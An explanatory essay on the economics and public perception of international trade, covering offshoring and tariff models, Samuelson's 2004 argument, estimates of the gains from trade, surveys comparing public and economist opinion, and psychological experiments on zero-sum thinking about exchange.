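The effect of offshoring on pay depends heavily on the model's assumptions, as Bhagwati and colleagues show with three small models. In the first, an economy makes one product with labour and capital, and firms become able to hire cheaper foreign workers over the internet. In an invented example, 100 home workers earn 20 each, foreigners will work for 16, and firms hire 40 of them. Home pay falls to 16, so home workers lose 400 in total. Owners of capital gain about 480, made up of the 400 that home workers lose and about 80 that the foreign workers produce beyond their wages. The country as a whole therefore gains about 80.

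The second model is a version of the specific-factors model. Skilled workers can work in either of two industries, one that also uses unskilled workers and one that also uses capital. Offshoring skilled work lowers skilled pay at home but raises unskilled pay and the return on capital, provided world prices do not change.

In the third model everyone gains. Suppose the world prices of cars and outfits stay at 30, which keeps both wages at 10. Preparing a tax return takes an hour of each kind of labour, so it costs 20. An Indian firm then offers the same service online for 15. The home tax preparers move into making cars and outfits at their old wages, and everybody pays less for tax returns. The imported service does not lower the price of anything the country still makes, so nobody's wage falls.

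### Could the winners pay the losers?

The standard reply is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Economists call this the compensation test. To see how it works in the clothing example, suppose the country has 90 hours of each kind of labour, enough to make 30 cars and 30 outfits, and everyone spends half their income on cars and half on outfits.

| | Pay per hour before | Pay per hour after | Change in real income |
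|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled workers | 10 | 8 | −16% |
| Skilled workers | 10 | 11 | +16% |
| Whole country (average) | 10 | 9.50 | +0.14% |

Before the price fell, an hour's pay bought a sixth of a car and a sixth of an outfit. The same purchases now cost 9.50. Low-skilled workers are 1.50 short, and skilled workers have 1.50 to spare. If the government takes 1.50 from each hour of skilled pay and gives it to the low-skilled, everyone can buy what they bought before. Because clothes are now relatively cheap, they can do slightly better by buying more clothes and fewer cars, which produces the 0.14 per cent gain.

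The total gain is so small partly because the fixed recipes stop the country from making more cars and fewer clothes. Even so, the example shows how a change can shift a lot of income between groups while adding very little to the total, in which case a politician who sees mostly the shift has noticed the larger effect.

Stolper and Samuelson relied on the compensation test when they denied that their result gave protectionists any "political ammunition". They argued that if world prices do not change, free trade harms one group by less than it benefits the other, so it is always possible to "bribe the suffering factor". By 2004 Samuelson was more sceptical. He asked whether non-economists should accept this argument when there is no evidence that anyone has paid the compensation or will pay it, and he compared economists who rely on that argument to Marie Antoinette recommending cake.

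Bhagwati and colleagues want the government to pay at least some of it. They support extending the American aid programme for factory workers displaced by imports to cover people who lose their jobs to offshoring. They also favour wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker's new job pays less. But a low-skilled worker who expects no such help and therefore opposes cheap clothing imports may understand the model correctly.

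### When a tariff can pay

So far the country has had no influence on world prices. A large country has some, so a moderate tariff can serve it better than free trade. Suppose it imports all its tyres, 100 million a year at $20 each, and imposes a tariff of $4. Its drivers now pay $22 and buy 80 million, while the foreign makers, who have lost sales, accept $18. The government collects $320 million. Drivers lose $160 million on the tyres they still buy and about $20 million from going without the others, so the country as a whole gains about $140 million.

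The foreign makers lose $180 million, so the world is $40 million poorer. If supply and demand follow straight lines through these figures, the best tariff for the country is about $6.70, and any tariff above about $13.30 leaves it worse off than free trade. A small country whose purchases do not affect the world price cannot gain this way.

The other country can impose a matching tariff on a similar American export. Each country then gains $140 million on what it buys and loses $180 million on what it sells, so both end up $40 million worse off. Bhagwati and colleagues accept that the argument for a tariff works in theory, but they doubt that governments have the information to set the right one, and they expect retaliation to leave everyone worse off.

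The popular idea that foreigners pay part of a tariff is therefore correct for a large country. They pay half of it in the example, but only because the invented figures make foreign supply and home demand equally responsive to price. Economists cannot work out the share for a real tariff from theory alone.

### Samuelson's argument about progress abroad

In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, published at the height of the outsourcing dispute, Samuelson (2004) criticised colleagues including Mankiw and Bhagwati. He wrote that they had been assuring the public that the American winners from globalisation must gain more than the losers lose. He called this "dead wrong" as a general rule because it overlooks losses like England's when Portugal got better at making cloth, an English export.

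In Samuelson's example, America has 100 workers, who can each make 2 units of good 1 or half a unit of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, who can each make a twentieth of a unit of good 1 or a fifth of a unit of good 2. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the amounts of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

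Without trade, America makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, which comes to a real income of 50, or 0.5 per head. With trade, America makes 200 units of good 1, China makes 200 of good 2, and they exchange half. America then has 100 units of each, and its income per head doubles to 1.0. What happens next depends on where China improves:

| | American income per head | Chinese income per head |
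|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Free trade, after China gets better at good 2, which it exports | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Free trade, after China gets better at good 1, which America exports | 0.5 | 0.20 |

In the third row, Chinese workers have become four times as productive in good 2, and America benefits from cheaper imports. In the last row, they have instead become sixteen times as productive in good 1. Opportunity costs are the same in both countries, so trade stops and America loses all its gains from trade. World income still rises because China gains more than America loses.

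America can lose from China's rising productivity even when trade grows. In another of Samuelson's examples, both countries at first make a third good. China then doubles its productivity in that good, and America stops making it and imports it instead. Trade grows, but American income falls by 20.6 per cent.

Critics of free trade welcomed the paper. The Nation's *Defunct Economists* took it to show that free trade "can turn into a very ugly loser for the wealthy country". But Samuelson himself warned that a democracy trying to defend itself against such losses may end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". Closing the border would not undo America's loss, just as a tariff would not have undone England's. In the three-good case, ending trade would cut American income by a further fifth.

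Bhagwati and colleagues accept Samuelson's logic but say it is old, since Harry Johnson published the basic result in 1955, when Europeans were worried about American growth. They also distinguish foreign progress from outsourcing, which comes from better communications. Samuelson blurred the two by illustrating his argument about foreign progress with bank call handlers in South Dakota who lost their jobs to a firm in Bombay.

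They also doubted that the harmful kind of progress would happen. They expected Indian and Chinese growth to stay concentrated for some time in the basic computer services that America already imported, which would make those imports cheaper. Intel's head, Craig Barrett, had warned that the two countries would soon have 300 million highly skilled workers, which they thought was almost ludicrous. If Indian and Chinese skills eventually approached American levels, they expected the countries to trade different varieties of similar services, much as rich countries already do with goods.

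The distinction between outsourcing and foreign progress is good, but the rest of the reply is a forecast, and Samuelson's arithmetic does not depend on that forecast. Panagariya testified the following year that the conventional case for free trade survived the outsourcing critics "without so much as a scratch". His paper is more careful and makes an exception for large countries.

### How large are the gains?

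Samuelson chose numbers that made trade double American income. To estimate the real gains, economists ask how much income a country would lose if it stopped trading altogether. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that a whole family of models leads to the same short formula:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes on home goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between home goods and imports. If ε is 5, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5 per cent relative to purchases of home goods.

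In 2000 the United States spent 7 per cent of its total spending on imports, so λ, the share spent on domestic goods, was 0.93. Ending all trade would cost about 1.4 per cent of income with an elasticity of 5, or 0.7 per cent with an elasticity of 10.

The formula uses people's response to prices to estimate how much they value imports. If buyers switch easily to home goods when import prices rise, those goods must be good substitutes, so losing the imports would do less harm. For small changes, the percentage loss of income equals the percentage rise in λ divided by ε. Going from 0.93 to 1 is a rise of about 7.5 per cent, and dividing by 5 gives 1.5 per cent, close to the exact answer.

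The models in this family differ a good deal. In some, each country makes its own distinctive goods. Others extend Ricardo's model to many goods, and in still others only the more productive firms export. After economists had spent a decade collecting detailed data on firms, Arkolakis and colleagues asked how much this had changed estimates of the gains from trade and answered, "So far, not much."

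Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, applied the formula to 2008 data for 27 members of the European Union and 13 other large economies, again with an elasticity of 5. The gains were 1.5 per cent of income for Brazil, 1.7 per cent for Japan and 1.8 per cent for the United States. Smaller countries gained more, with 7.6 per cent for Slovakia, 8.0 per cent for Ireland and 8.1 per cent for Hungary. The formula implies that imports made up about a third of Hungary's total spending but only about 9 per cent of that of the United States, because a large country can find most of what it needs within its own borders.

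More detailed models give larger estimates of the gains from trade, for two main reasons. One is that some imports are much harder to replace than others, which a single average elasticity hides. Suppose imports make up 7 per cent of spending in every industry, but half of spending goes to industries with an elasticity of 9 and half to those with an elasticity of 1. The average is still 5, but the loss from ending trade rises from 1.4 to about 4 per cent, nearly all of it from the goods that are hard to replace.

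Firms also import parts and materials. When these become more expensive, so do the home goods made from them, including goods that other home firms use as parts. If such inputs make up half of production costs, the 1.4 per cent loss doubles to about 2.9 per cent. With both changes together, the loss is nearly 8 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any country, but Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare also find that allowing for several industries and traded inputs raises the measured gains significantly.

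By the simplest estimate, ending all trade would permanently lower income in the United States by roughly one year's ordinary economic growth. A realistic figure is probably several times that, but both are far smaller than the ruin or riches that politicians tend to promise. An ordinary tariff would usually cost much less than ending all trade. These estimates are also averages for the whole country, so they would hardly change if one group lost a sixth of its income and another gained the same amount.

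The weakest part of the calculation is probably the elasticity. Economists estimate it from existing trade, at existing trade costs, and then apply it to a country with no imports. If the last imports a country would give up include a mineral or a medicine that no home firm can supply, the true loss could be considerably larger than the calculated one.

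## Surveys of the public and of economists

Few pollsters have asked the public and economists the same questions about trade, which is necessary to compare their views. For the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996), the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University interviewed 1,511 American adults by telephone, along with 250 economists. The economists were randomly sampled from American Economic Association members who had a doctorate, worked full time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. The gaps between the two groups on trade were far larger than the margins of error, which were 3 percentage points for the public and 7 for the economists.

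| | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sending jobs overseas are a major reason the economy is not doing better | 68% | 6% |
| Trade agreements have cost American jobs | 54% | 5% |
| Trade agreements have made little difference to American jobs | 27% | 42% |
| Trade agreements have helped create American jobs | 17% | 50% |
| Trade agreements are good for the economy | 55% | 89% |
| New technology, foreign competition and downsizing will turn out well for the country within 20 years | 43% | 93% |

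The widest of these gaps is over jobs sent abroad. When interviewers asked which of seven business-related reasons was most important for the economy's troubles, 31 per cent of the public chose jobs going overseas, compared with 1 per cent of the economists. The public chose it more often than any other reason. The two groups still differ by 50 points about the effects 20 years ahead (last row), which suggests that they don't disagree simply because economists are more patient.

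The public was less hostile to trade agreements. Fifty-four per cent said the agreements reduced the number of jobs, but only 28 per cent said they were bad for the economy, so at least 26 per cent must have thought the agreements reduced jobs without thinking them bad for the economy. Krugman's reasoning during the NAFTA debate implies that trade agreements hardly change the total number of jobs. Oddly, only 42 per cent of the economists chose that answer, while half chose the politicians' claim that trade creates jobs.

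Some answers can be checked against official figures. The public's average guess at the unemployment rate was 20.6 per cent, when the true figure was between 5 and 6. No official figure exists for the effect of trade agreements on the economy, so the survey shows that the public and economists disagree about it, but not which group is right.

Two-thirds of the economists also said their family's income had risen faster than the cost of living over the previous five years, compared with 14 per cent of the public. *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (Blendon 1997) observes that people's own experiences gave them a different picture of the economy from the official statistics. Perhaps economists approve of trade because they have done well financially.

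### Caplan's "enlightened public"

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, used the same survey to test that suspicion. *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (2001) scores answers about jobs sent overseas as 0 for "not a reason", 1 for "minor reason" and 2 for "major reason". The public averages 1.59 and the economists 0.47.

He then estimates how answers vary with income, job security, income growth, age, sex, race, party and ideology, and how much economists still differ from people who match them on all of these. He uses the estimates to calculate how average Americans would answer if they had doctorates in economics but were otherwise unchanged, and calls this hypothetical group the "enlightened public". On jobs sent overseas, the enlightened public would score 1.59, the same as the real public, if economists' comfortable lives and politics explained the whole gap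 between the two groups' answers, and 0.47 if they explained none of it.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan reports that self-interest explains less than 20 per cent of the gap across the survey. If it explained a fifth of the gap on the overseas-jobs question, the enlightened public would score about 0.7, still close to the economists. Adjusting for ideology slightly widens the gap, because the typical economist in the sample was a moderate Democrat rather than the free-market conservative of popular belief.

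Caplan concludes that the public suffers from "antiforeign bias", a tendency to underestimate the economic benefits of dealing with foreigners. He points out that nobody worries about the trade balance between California and Nevada. He thinks the bias matters because it runs in one direction. If uninformed voters made random mistakes about tariffs, the mistakes would cancel out and the informed minority would decide elections. But if most of them overrate tariffs, politicians have to offer more protection than voters would want if they knew its effects.

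The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman replied in *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that people can be open-minded and logical and still get economics wrong if they have never encountered the arguments. Ignorance could also produce one-sided mistakes, since a lost job is easier to notice than the jobs that lower prices create elsewhere.

A more basic objection is that Caplan treats economists' answers as the truth. He concedes in an Econlib essay that his analysis takes their expertise for granted. He can control for income and party, because some non-economists are rich and some economists are Republicans, but not for anything that economists share because of their training or that led them to choose economics. In the 1930s his method would have counted the popular fear of cheap foreign labour as a bias, but a few years later Stolper and Samuelson found some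 truth in it.

Caplan finds that among ordinary Americans, more education moves opinion in the same direction as a doctorate in economics on 19 of the survey's 37 questions, and in the opposite direction on only two. Going from the lowest to the highest level of education has more than half the effect of the doctorate. He takes this as evidence that people who think more clearly and know more agree with economists. People with secure jobs and rising incomes also answer more like economists, though people with high incomes do not. The survey's wording allows another explanation, because someone who takes "the economy" to mean ordinary people's jobs and wages is answering a different question from an economist who takes it to mean total income.

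### Telling people what the experts think

In 2012 the radio programme *Planet Money* invented a presidential candidate with a platform of policies that economists of different political views agreed on. Focus groups disliked the platform. Sapienza and Zingales (2013) investigated why in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*. They simplified the wording of 19 questions that the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business had put to a panel of 41 prominent economists, then asked those questions in telephone surveys of about 1,000 American households each.

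On average, the public's and the economists' rates of agreement differed by 35 percentage points. Ninety-five per cent of the economists agreed that the North American Free Trade Agreement had made Americans better off on average, compared with 46 per cent of the public. The public was more likely to agree that "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment, by 76 per cent to 11 per cent, though nearly a third of the economists were unsure. The average gap was still 30 points when the economists were compared only with Democrats who trusted markets, the group closest to them politically.

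Another round of the survey tested whether people disagree with economists only because they do not know what economists think. Interviewers began three of the questions with the words "Nearly all economic experts agree that". Agreement that NAFTA had been good for Americans rose from 46 to 51 per cent, barely more than chance could produce in samples of this size. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 per cent.

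This is good evidence that people do not simply defer to economists. It is weaker evidence about whether knowledge matters, because the interviewers gave people the experts' conclusion without the reasons for it. Stefanie Stantcheva and others have since tried explaining the reasons in survey experiments.

Sapienza and Zingales think the most likely explanation is that people distrust assumptions that economists take for granted. Their best evidence comes from a question about petrol taxes. Economists prefer such a tax to fuel-efficiency rules for cars, assuming that the government can return the revenue to the public. When interviewers told supporters of the rules that the government would lower other taxes in return, only 17 per cent changed their minds, and half of the rest said they did not trust the government to do so. They did not run the same test on trade, but a promise to compensate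 workers who lose from imports is open to the same doubt, and Blinder's account of the American record suggests that the doubt is reasonable.

People may also be thinking about someone other than the average citizen. Sapienza suggested to WAMC (2013), a public radio station, that economists average over the whole country while others think of themselves, people they know or those who lose out. Of the people who said that NAFTA had left the average citizen worse off, 20 per cent said this was because they were worse off themselves. That may be a good reason to oppose the agreement, but it is poor evidence about the average citizen. CEPR, a Washington think tank, adds that a fully informed economist could oppose NAFTA because of who gained and who lost. It expects that many economists would oppose a trade deal that exposed doctors, lawyers and economists to foreign competition while protecting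 everyone else.

Economists also take questions more literally than the public does. Of the economists, 92 per cent agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 per cent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, agreement was nearly the same for both statements, at 46 and 43 per cent. Read literally, the NAFTA statement is true even if the average American gained only a dollar, so the 95 per cent of economists who agreed with it could have believed that the gain was very small.

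The Booth panel still votes on trade, and its members agree more about the direction of effects than about their size. *Tariffs and the Economy*, from the Clark Center, which now runs the panel, summarises more than a decade of polls. It reports that the experts tend to believe that protection lowers welfare and growth and raises prices, but often cannot say by how much. In one poll, 74 per cent agreed that disruption from new tariffs and trade wars would measurably slow world growth over five years, and 2 per cent disagreed. They were much less sure whether doubling tariffs on Chinese solar components would substantially increase American clean-technology employment. Forty per cent said no, 18 per cent said yes and 38 per cent were uncertain.

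In 2025 the Clark Center asked whether the Federal Reserve should assume that tariffs would have no measurable effect on inflation by the summer of 2026. Richard Thaler of Chicago replied, "Why assume that?" His colleague Anil Kashyap would have assumed it if the tariffs had stopped changing.

The Clark Center also asked the panel whether it agreed that the long-run gains from freer trade are much larger than any effects on employment. Daron Acemoglu of MIT commented that "economists often understate short-term employment costs", which fall unequally, much as Daschle had told the Senate.

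### Does misunderstanding explain the gap?

Baron and Kemp (2004), in *Support for trade restrictions, attitudes, and understanding of comparative advantage*, tested whether people who oppose imports understand Ricardo's argument. Their questions asked how two producers should divide the work of making the parts of a computer or a motorbike. In one, two branches of a firm in the same country make parts for motorbikes:

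| | Cost of an engine | Cost of a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | $100 | $80 |
| Branch B | $180 | $100 |

Neither branch can hire, but workers can switch between engines and frames. Branch A makes both parts more cheaply than Branch B. A should concentrate on engines and B on frames, because an engine costs A as much as 1.25 frames and costs B as much as 1.8. The tempting wrong answers are to give A all the work or to split the work equally. An easier version cuts B's engine cost to $80, so that each branch is cheaper at one part.

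Baron and Kemp found that most people understood the principle poorly, and that those who understood it less wanted more limits on imports. Kemp (2008), in *Lay attitudes to trade with low-wage countries*, repeated half of the test with 68 New Zealanders. Scores could range from −8 to 8, with 0 for always splitting the work equally, and the average was 3. The correlation between score and support for restrictions was −0.34, so scores accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

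The scoring of the motorbike question has a small flaw, because full marks require A to make all the engines and B all the frames. If each branch now makes 100 motorbikes, this plan would produce 180 engines and 280 frames, enough for only 180 motorbikes, down from the current 200. The best plan is for A to make only engines while B makes all the frames and about 36 engines, which yields about 215 motorbikes. Anyone who worked this out would lose half a point, but that is far too little to explain the low average.

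Misunderstanding therefore seems to account for some opposition to imports, but probably not most of it. Even the 12 per cent may overstate the role of misunderstanding, because schooling could both improve people's scores and separately make them friendlier to trade. People may also know more about tariffs than economists fear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs*, based on a survey a year into the new American tariffs, describes the public as well informed about their effects.

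### Concern for workers abroad

Kemp mainly wanted to know why people object to imports from low-wage countries in particular. He gave 65 New Zealanders eight short descriptions of imported goods and asked how much they would restrict each, from 1 (no limits) to 9 (a complete ban). The descriptions varied in whether New Zealand made similar goods, whether the foreign workers earned more or less than New Zealanders, and whether the foreign owners made "very good" profits or only some.

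Competition with local firms had the largest effect, raising the average score from 3.58 to 5.30. Low foreign wages raised it from 3.81 to 5.07. Low wages mattered more when the owners were doing very well. Very good profits raised the score by 1.10 points for goods from low-wage countries, compared with 0.30 for those from high-wage countries. Low wages did not matter more when a local firm stood to lose business, although they should have if people disliked low wages abroad because they feared for jobs at home.

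Seventy-five east Germans showed a similar pattern. Low wages made no clear difference to them overall, but they too were especially reluctant to buy from low-wage countries whose business owners made very good profits. Unemployment was about 15 per cent in their region and less than 5 per cent in New Zealand, yet they were no more eager than the New Zealanders to block imports that competed with local goods.

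People's extra reluctance to buy from low-wage countries was also unrelated to their scores on the comparative-advantage test (the correlation was −0.05). Kemp infers that many people object to what they see as exploitation. His samples were small, and student interviewers recruited many participants from among people they knew, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But he found the same reaction to profits in two quite different countries.

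An economist might reply that refusing to buy the shirts leaves the workers who make them worse off, and Kemp himself doubts that the concern is well founded, since the workers may have no better alternative. If they are right, people with this concern are mistaken about how a boycott affects foreigners, and explaining how trade raises income at home would not correct that mistake.

### Do people follow their own interests?

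The Stolper–Samuelson theorem implies that skilled workers gain from trade in rich countries and lose in poor ones. *Individual Attitudes Towards Trade* (Jäkel and Smolka, 2011) looked for the same pattern in opinions, using a 2007 survey of more than 40,000 people in 47 countries. Other things equal, highly skilled Americans were up to 12 percentage points more likely than less skilled Americans to favour free trade, while highly skilled Ethiopians were 8 points less likely than less skilled Ethiopians to do so.

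Earlier researchers had objected that educated people might like trade because they understand economics or feel more open to foreign cultures. Jäkel and Smolka controlled for economic awareness and nationalist feeling, and the pattern remained. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Caplan's reading of education. If schooling simply brought people closer to the truth about trade, educated Ethiopians should like trade more than their less educated neighbours do. In America, the educated are also the people the theorem predicts will gain from trade, so researchers cannot easily separate knowledge from self-interest using American surveys alone.

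Twelve points is still a modest difference, and many skilled people oppose trade while many unskilled people support it. Jäkel and Smolka did not test whether opinions divide by industry, as the specific-factors model would suggest, partly because they lacked data.

### Opportunity or threat, 1992 to 2026

Since 1992 the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans whether they see foreign trade more as "an opportunity for economic growth through increased U.S. exports" or as "a threat to the economy from foreign imports". The older figures below come from *Polling News*, on the Republican strategist Karl Rove's website, and from NJBIA (2020), a New Jersey business association. The low reading of 61 per cent comes from Gallup's *Trade*, and the latest two figures come from Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026).

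| Year | Opportunity | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 44% | 48% |
| 2000 | 56% | 36% |
| 2008 | 41% | 52% |
| 2012 | 46% | 46% |
| 2018 | 70% | 25% |
| 2020 | 79% | under 20% |
| 2024 | 61% | |
| 2025 | 81% | |
| 2026 | 82% | 13% |

The share of Americans who see trade as an opportunity jumped 20 points between 2024 and 2025, too fast for better knowledge of economics to explain. Gallup has linked earlier swings to unemployment, because more people see trade as a threat when jobs are scarce, but it attributes recent swings largely to party. Republicans' views have moved the most since 2017, probably because they trusted Donald Trump to negotiate good trade deals and did not trust Joe Biden. Even so, majorities of every group saw trade as an opportunity in February 2026, including 74 per cent of Republicans and 89 per cent of Democrats.

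Gallup's question presents exports as the opportunity in trade and imports as the threat. Someone who sees exports as the benefit of trade and imports as the drawback, the reverse of the economists' view, can therefore choose "opportunity". The 82 per cent figure does not mean that the public now shares Mankiw's view.

Polls that word the question differently find different majorities. When Verasight's *Nearly three-quarters of Americans say free trade agreements are good* (2026) offered only "good thing" and "bad thing", 73 per cent chose "good thing". When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about having no trade restrictions, so that consumers get the most choice and the lowest prices, 46 per cent were in favour, up from 31 per cent in 2024. Kemp cites earlier research in which opposition to imports grew when the question mentioned jobs.

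Stanford Public Pulse's *Basic Attitudes Toward Free Trade* compares questions from five national surveys between 2023 and 2026. It finds that Americans see trade as an opportunity and also favour limiting imports if that helps protect the national economy. The two answers are consistent because the second is conditional on the limits helping. Even an economist who doubts that import limits usually help could support them on that condition.

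## Psychological experiments on how people judge an exchange

Opinions about a country's trade mix beliefs about jobs, prices, foreigners and governments, so psychologists Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil asked people the simpler question of who is better off after Sally pays Tony $30 for a shirt. Most economists would say both are, because Sally would not have paid unless she wanted the shirt more than the $30, and Tony would not have sold it unless he wanted the $30 more than the shirt. The argument fails only if either of them was mistaken, deceived or forced.

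In the first experiment of *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018) recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded 14 who failed check questions. The rest read short descriptions of twelve exchanges. Four were purchases of goods, from a $2 chocolate bar to a $33,000 Toyota, four were purchases of services, such as a haircut, and four were barters, such as a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's one. Participants rated how much better or worse off each party was after the exchange, from −5 ("Worse than before") to 5 ("Better than before").

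The researchers added up the two ratings for each exchange. If the sum was zero or less, the participant had in effect denied that the exchange created a net gain. Most participants (88 per cent) did so at least once in twelve exchanges, but someone with only a 16 per cent chance of doing so each time would be just as likely to. On average, participants denied a net gain in 30 per cent of the exchanges, and more than half of those were barters.

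The ratings of each party are more informative:

| | Better off | No change | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| Sellers | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| People who bartered | 44% | 41% | 14% |

Participants thought buyers lost about five times as often as sellers did. The car purchase looked worst for the buyer, with 40 per cent saying the dealer had gained and the customer had lost. Only 17 per cent said the same of an hour's massage.

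A zero-sum belief holds that one side of an exchange can gain only what the other loses. The 88 per cent figure does not quite measure this, because it includes barters that participants thought had changed nothing for anyone and leaves out purchases where they gave the seller 3 and the buyer −1. *Win–win denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil 2022), the journal version of the research, uses the more accurate term in its title. Even so, the most common verdict on each of the eight purchases was that both sides had gained. The researchers responded, as quoted by Econlib, that economic theory implies this verdict for all or nearly all of the exchanges, so a bare majority is a poor result.

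### Money as wealth

Before Adam Smith, many writers on trade were mercantilists, who thought a country grew rich by selling goods for gold. Johnson and his co-authors suggest that people who have never heard of mercantilism reason similarly about individuals, judging how well off someone is by how much money the person has and overlooking what the money can buy. This would explain all three rows of the table, because a seller ends up with more money, a buyer with less, and people who barter with the same amount as before.

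The barter results are weaker evidence than they look. Johnson and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to think that neither party gained, since neither had to agree to the trade. But participants knew only that Angela had swapped a pencil for an eraser, or Vivian one hamburger for another. These swaps make only a tiny difference to either person's life, so 0 is a fair rating.

The researchers also tried describing prices in hours of work. If people overvalue money, they should judge a purchase more favourably when the description leaves money out. One group read that Sally, who earned $20 an hour after tax, had worked an hour and a half to pay for the shirt. The supplement to *Win–win denial* reports that this group judged buyers to have lost in 25 per cent of ratings, compared with 32 per cent in the original experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of "no change"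 ratings for barters fell more clearly, from 41 to 25 per cent. A group that saw both the price and the hours answered much like the original participants.

The researchers conclude that people's answers changed because the money was removed, not because the hours were added. But the clearest change was in the barters, whose original descriptions had not mentioned money. The effect on purchases was more reliable when the same people judged both kinds of description.

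### Taking the buyer's side

Participants may also have judged Sally's purchase by asking whether they would want the shirt themselves. If they would not pay $30 for it, they might see only that Sally is $30 poorer. To test this, the researchers gave a new group the same twelve exchanges with a reason added, such as "Sally made the purchase because she wanted the shirt". The reason should not change an economist's answer, since anyone who chooses to buy a shirt presumably wants it. Yet the share of participants who denied a net gain at least once fell from 88 to 39 per cent. In another group, which read more detailed reasons (Sally loves Taylor Swift, who once wore that kind of shirt), the share was 41 per cent.

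In both groups, participants thought buyers lost about an eighth of the time, compared with about a third before. But this compares separate groups of people, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers later showed the same people some exchanges with reasons and some without. Readers may also take the added sentence as a hint that Sally was happy with her shirt, because writers don't usually add a sentence for no reason.

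Two more experiments in the supplement support the idea that people put their own tastes in place of the buyer's. In one, participants imagined making the purchases themselves ("You go to Tony's clothing store") and thought they would lose 29 per cent of the time, about as often as Sally and the other named buyers. In the other, the researchers asked how well off Sally *believed* she was, and the figure for buyers fell to 21 per cent.

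Participants rarely thought the seller had lost, though they could just as easily have reasoned that Tony had given up a good shirt. Forgetting the buyer's tastes does not explain this. Even with the reasons added, participants thought the buyer had lost at least four times as often as they thought the seller had, so Johnson and his co-authors think people also overvalue money.

Part of this difference has a simpler explanation. Tony sells shirts every day, knows what they cost him and would soon close if he lost money on them, while Sally may never have bought from him before. A reader of Econlib's article made roughly this point. If participants suspected that sellers of goods know more about what they are selling, this would also help explain why they thought buyers lost more often on goods (37 per cent of the time) than on services (27 per cent). People who reason this way are drawing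 on sensible experience of shops and need not think that money is wealth.

### Did people read "better off" as "richer"?

In everyday speech, "better off" often means "richer". Sally does have $30 less, so a participant who read the question that way would have answered correctly. The researchers tested this possibility twice.

In the first test, the researchers asked how much each party had "benefited". Participants thought buyers lost 15 per cent of the time, about half the original figure, and sellers 4 per cent. But this wording may have made it too easy to say that buyers benefited, because a shirt can benefit a buyer without being worth the price.

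In the second, stricter test, participants read a definition of "better off" that covered money, convenience, health, pleasure and any other reason for making an exchange. They then had to apply it correctly to practice cases. In one, Judy finds a $5 bill but loses a concert ticket that she would have paid $50 for, so she is worse off. The 69 people who passed all the checks thought that buyers of goods ended up worse off 42 per cent of the time and sellers 2 per cent. The figure for buyers was no lower than in the original experiment, so a misreading of "better off" cannot be the main explanation.

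For half the exchanges in that test, the researchers first asked participants what each person in the exchange preferred, such as the shirt or the $30. All 69 participants said that every buyer preferred what they had bought, but they still thought the buyer had lost in 26 per cent of cases.

Many economists would call this a contradiction, because they count anyone who gets what they prefer as better off. But most people think someone can want something and be worse off for getting it, as smokers often are. A participant who thought the chocolate bar was bad for its buyer was following the researchers' own definition, which included health. It is harder to defend the judgment of the 35 per cent of original participants who thought that the shop had gained and the customer had lost from the sale of an $8 bottle of olive oil.

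### An evolutionary explanation

These experiments do not explain where the intuitions come from, but *Folk-economic beliefs* (2017), by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen, offers a theory. A folk-economic belief is a belief about the economy that is common among people untrained in economics, for example that imports destroy jobs or that rent control makes housing affordable.

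The two researchers find the usual explanations incomplete. They argue that ignorance would produce vague or random opinions, but the same few beliefs keep turning up. Self-interest does not explain why shoppers distrust the competitive markets that bring them cheap goods. They think Caplan's "antiforeign bias" mostly renames what it is supposed to explain.

Some researchers propose that people judge economic news with mental systems that evolved when humans lived in small groups of foragers. These systems work automatically, much as people recognise faces without knowing how they do it. One system detects free-riders, who take a benefit without contributing their share. Another helps people choose partners they can trust over many exchanges. This second system may make modern markets seem threatening, since buyers and sellers often don't know each other, may never meet again and may differ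 greatly in power.

They explain attitudes to trade mainly by a third system, which keeps track of alliances and treats a rival group's success as a loss. The reprint of the article in Boyer (2021), *How People Think about the Economy*, gives the example of a headline about China selling more to the United States than to Russia. An American reader thinks of nations as rival alliances and of selling as receiving resources, so China's sales feel like an American loss. This reaction would have made sense when neighbouring groups competed for the same territory. A politician who says that imports harm the country is then easier to believe and remember than an economist who says the opposite. The theory does not imply that everyone must think this way, and people can learn economics, but it takes effort.

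Two predictions about trade follow. The first is that people will worry much more about trade between countries than about trade within one. Americans, for example, would find it easy to believe that China's prosperity hurts the United States but hard to believe that development in Vermont hurts Texas. The second is that people will object less to trade with a long-standing ally such as Britain than to the same trade with a rival such as China.

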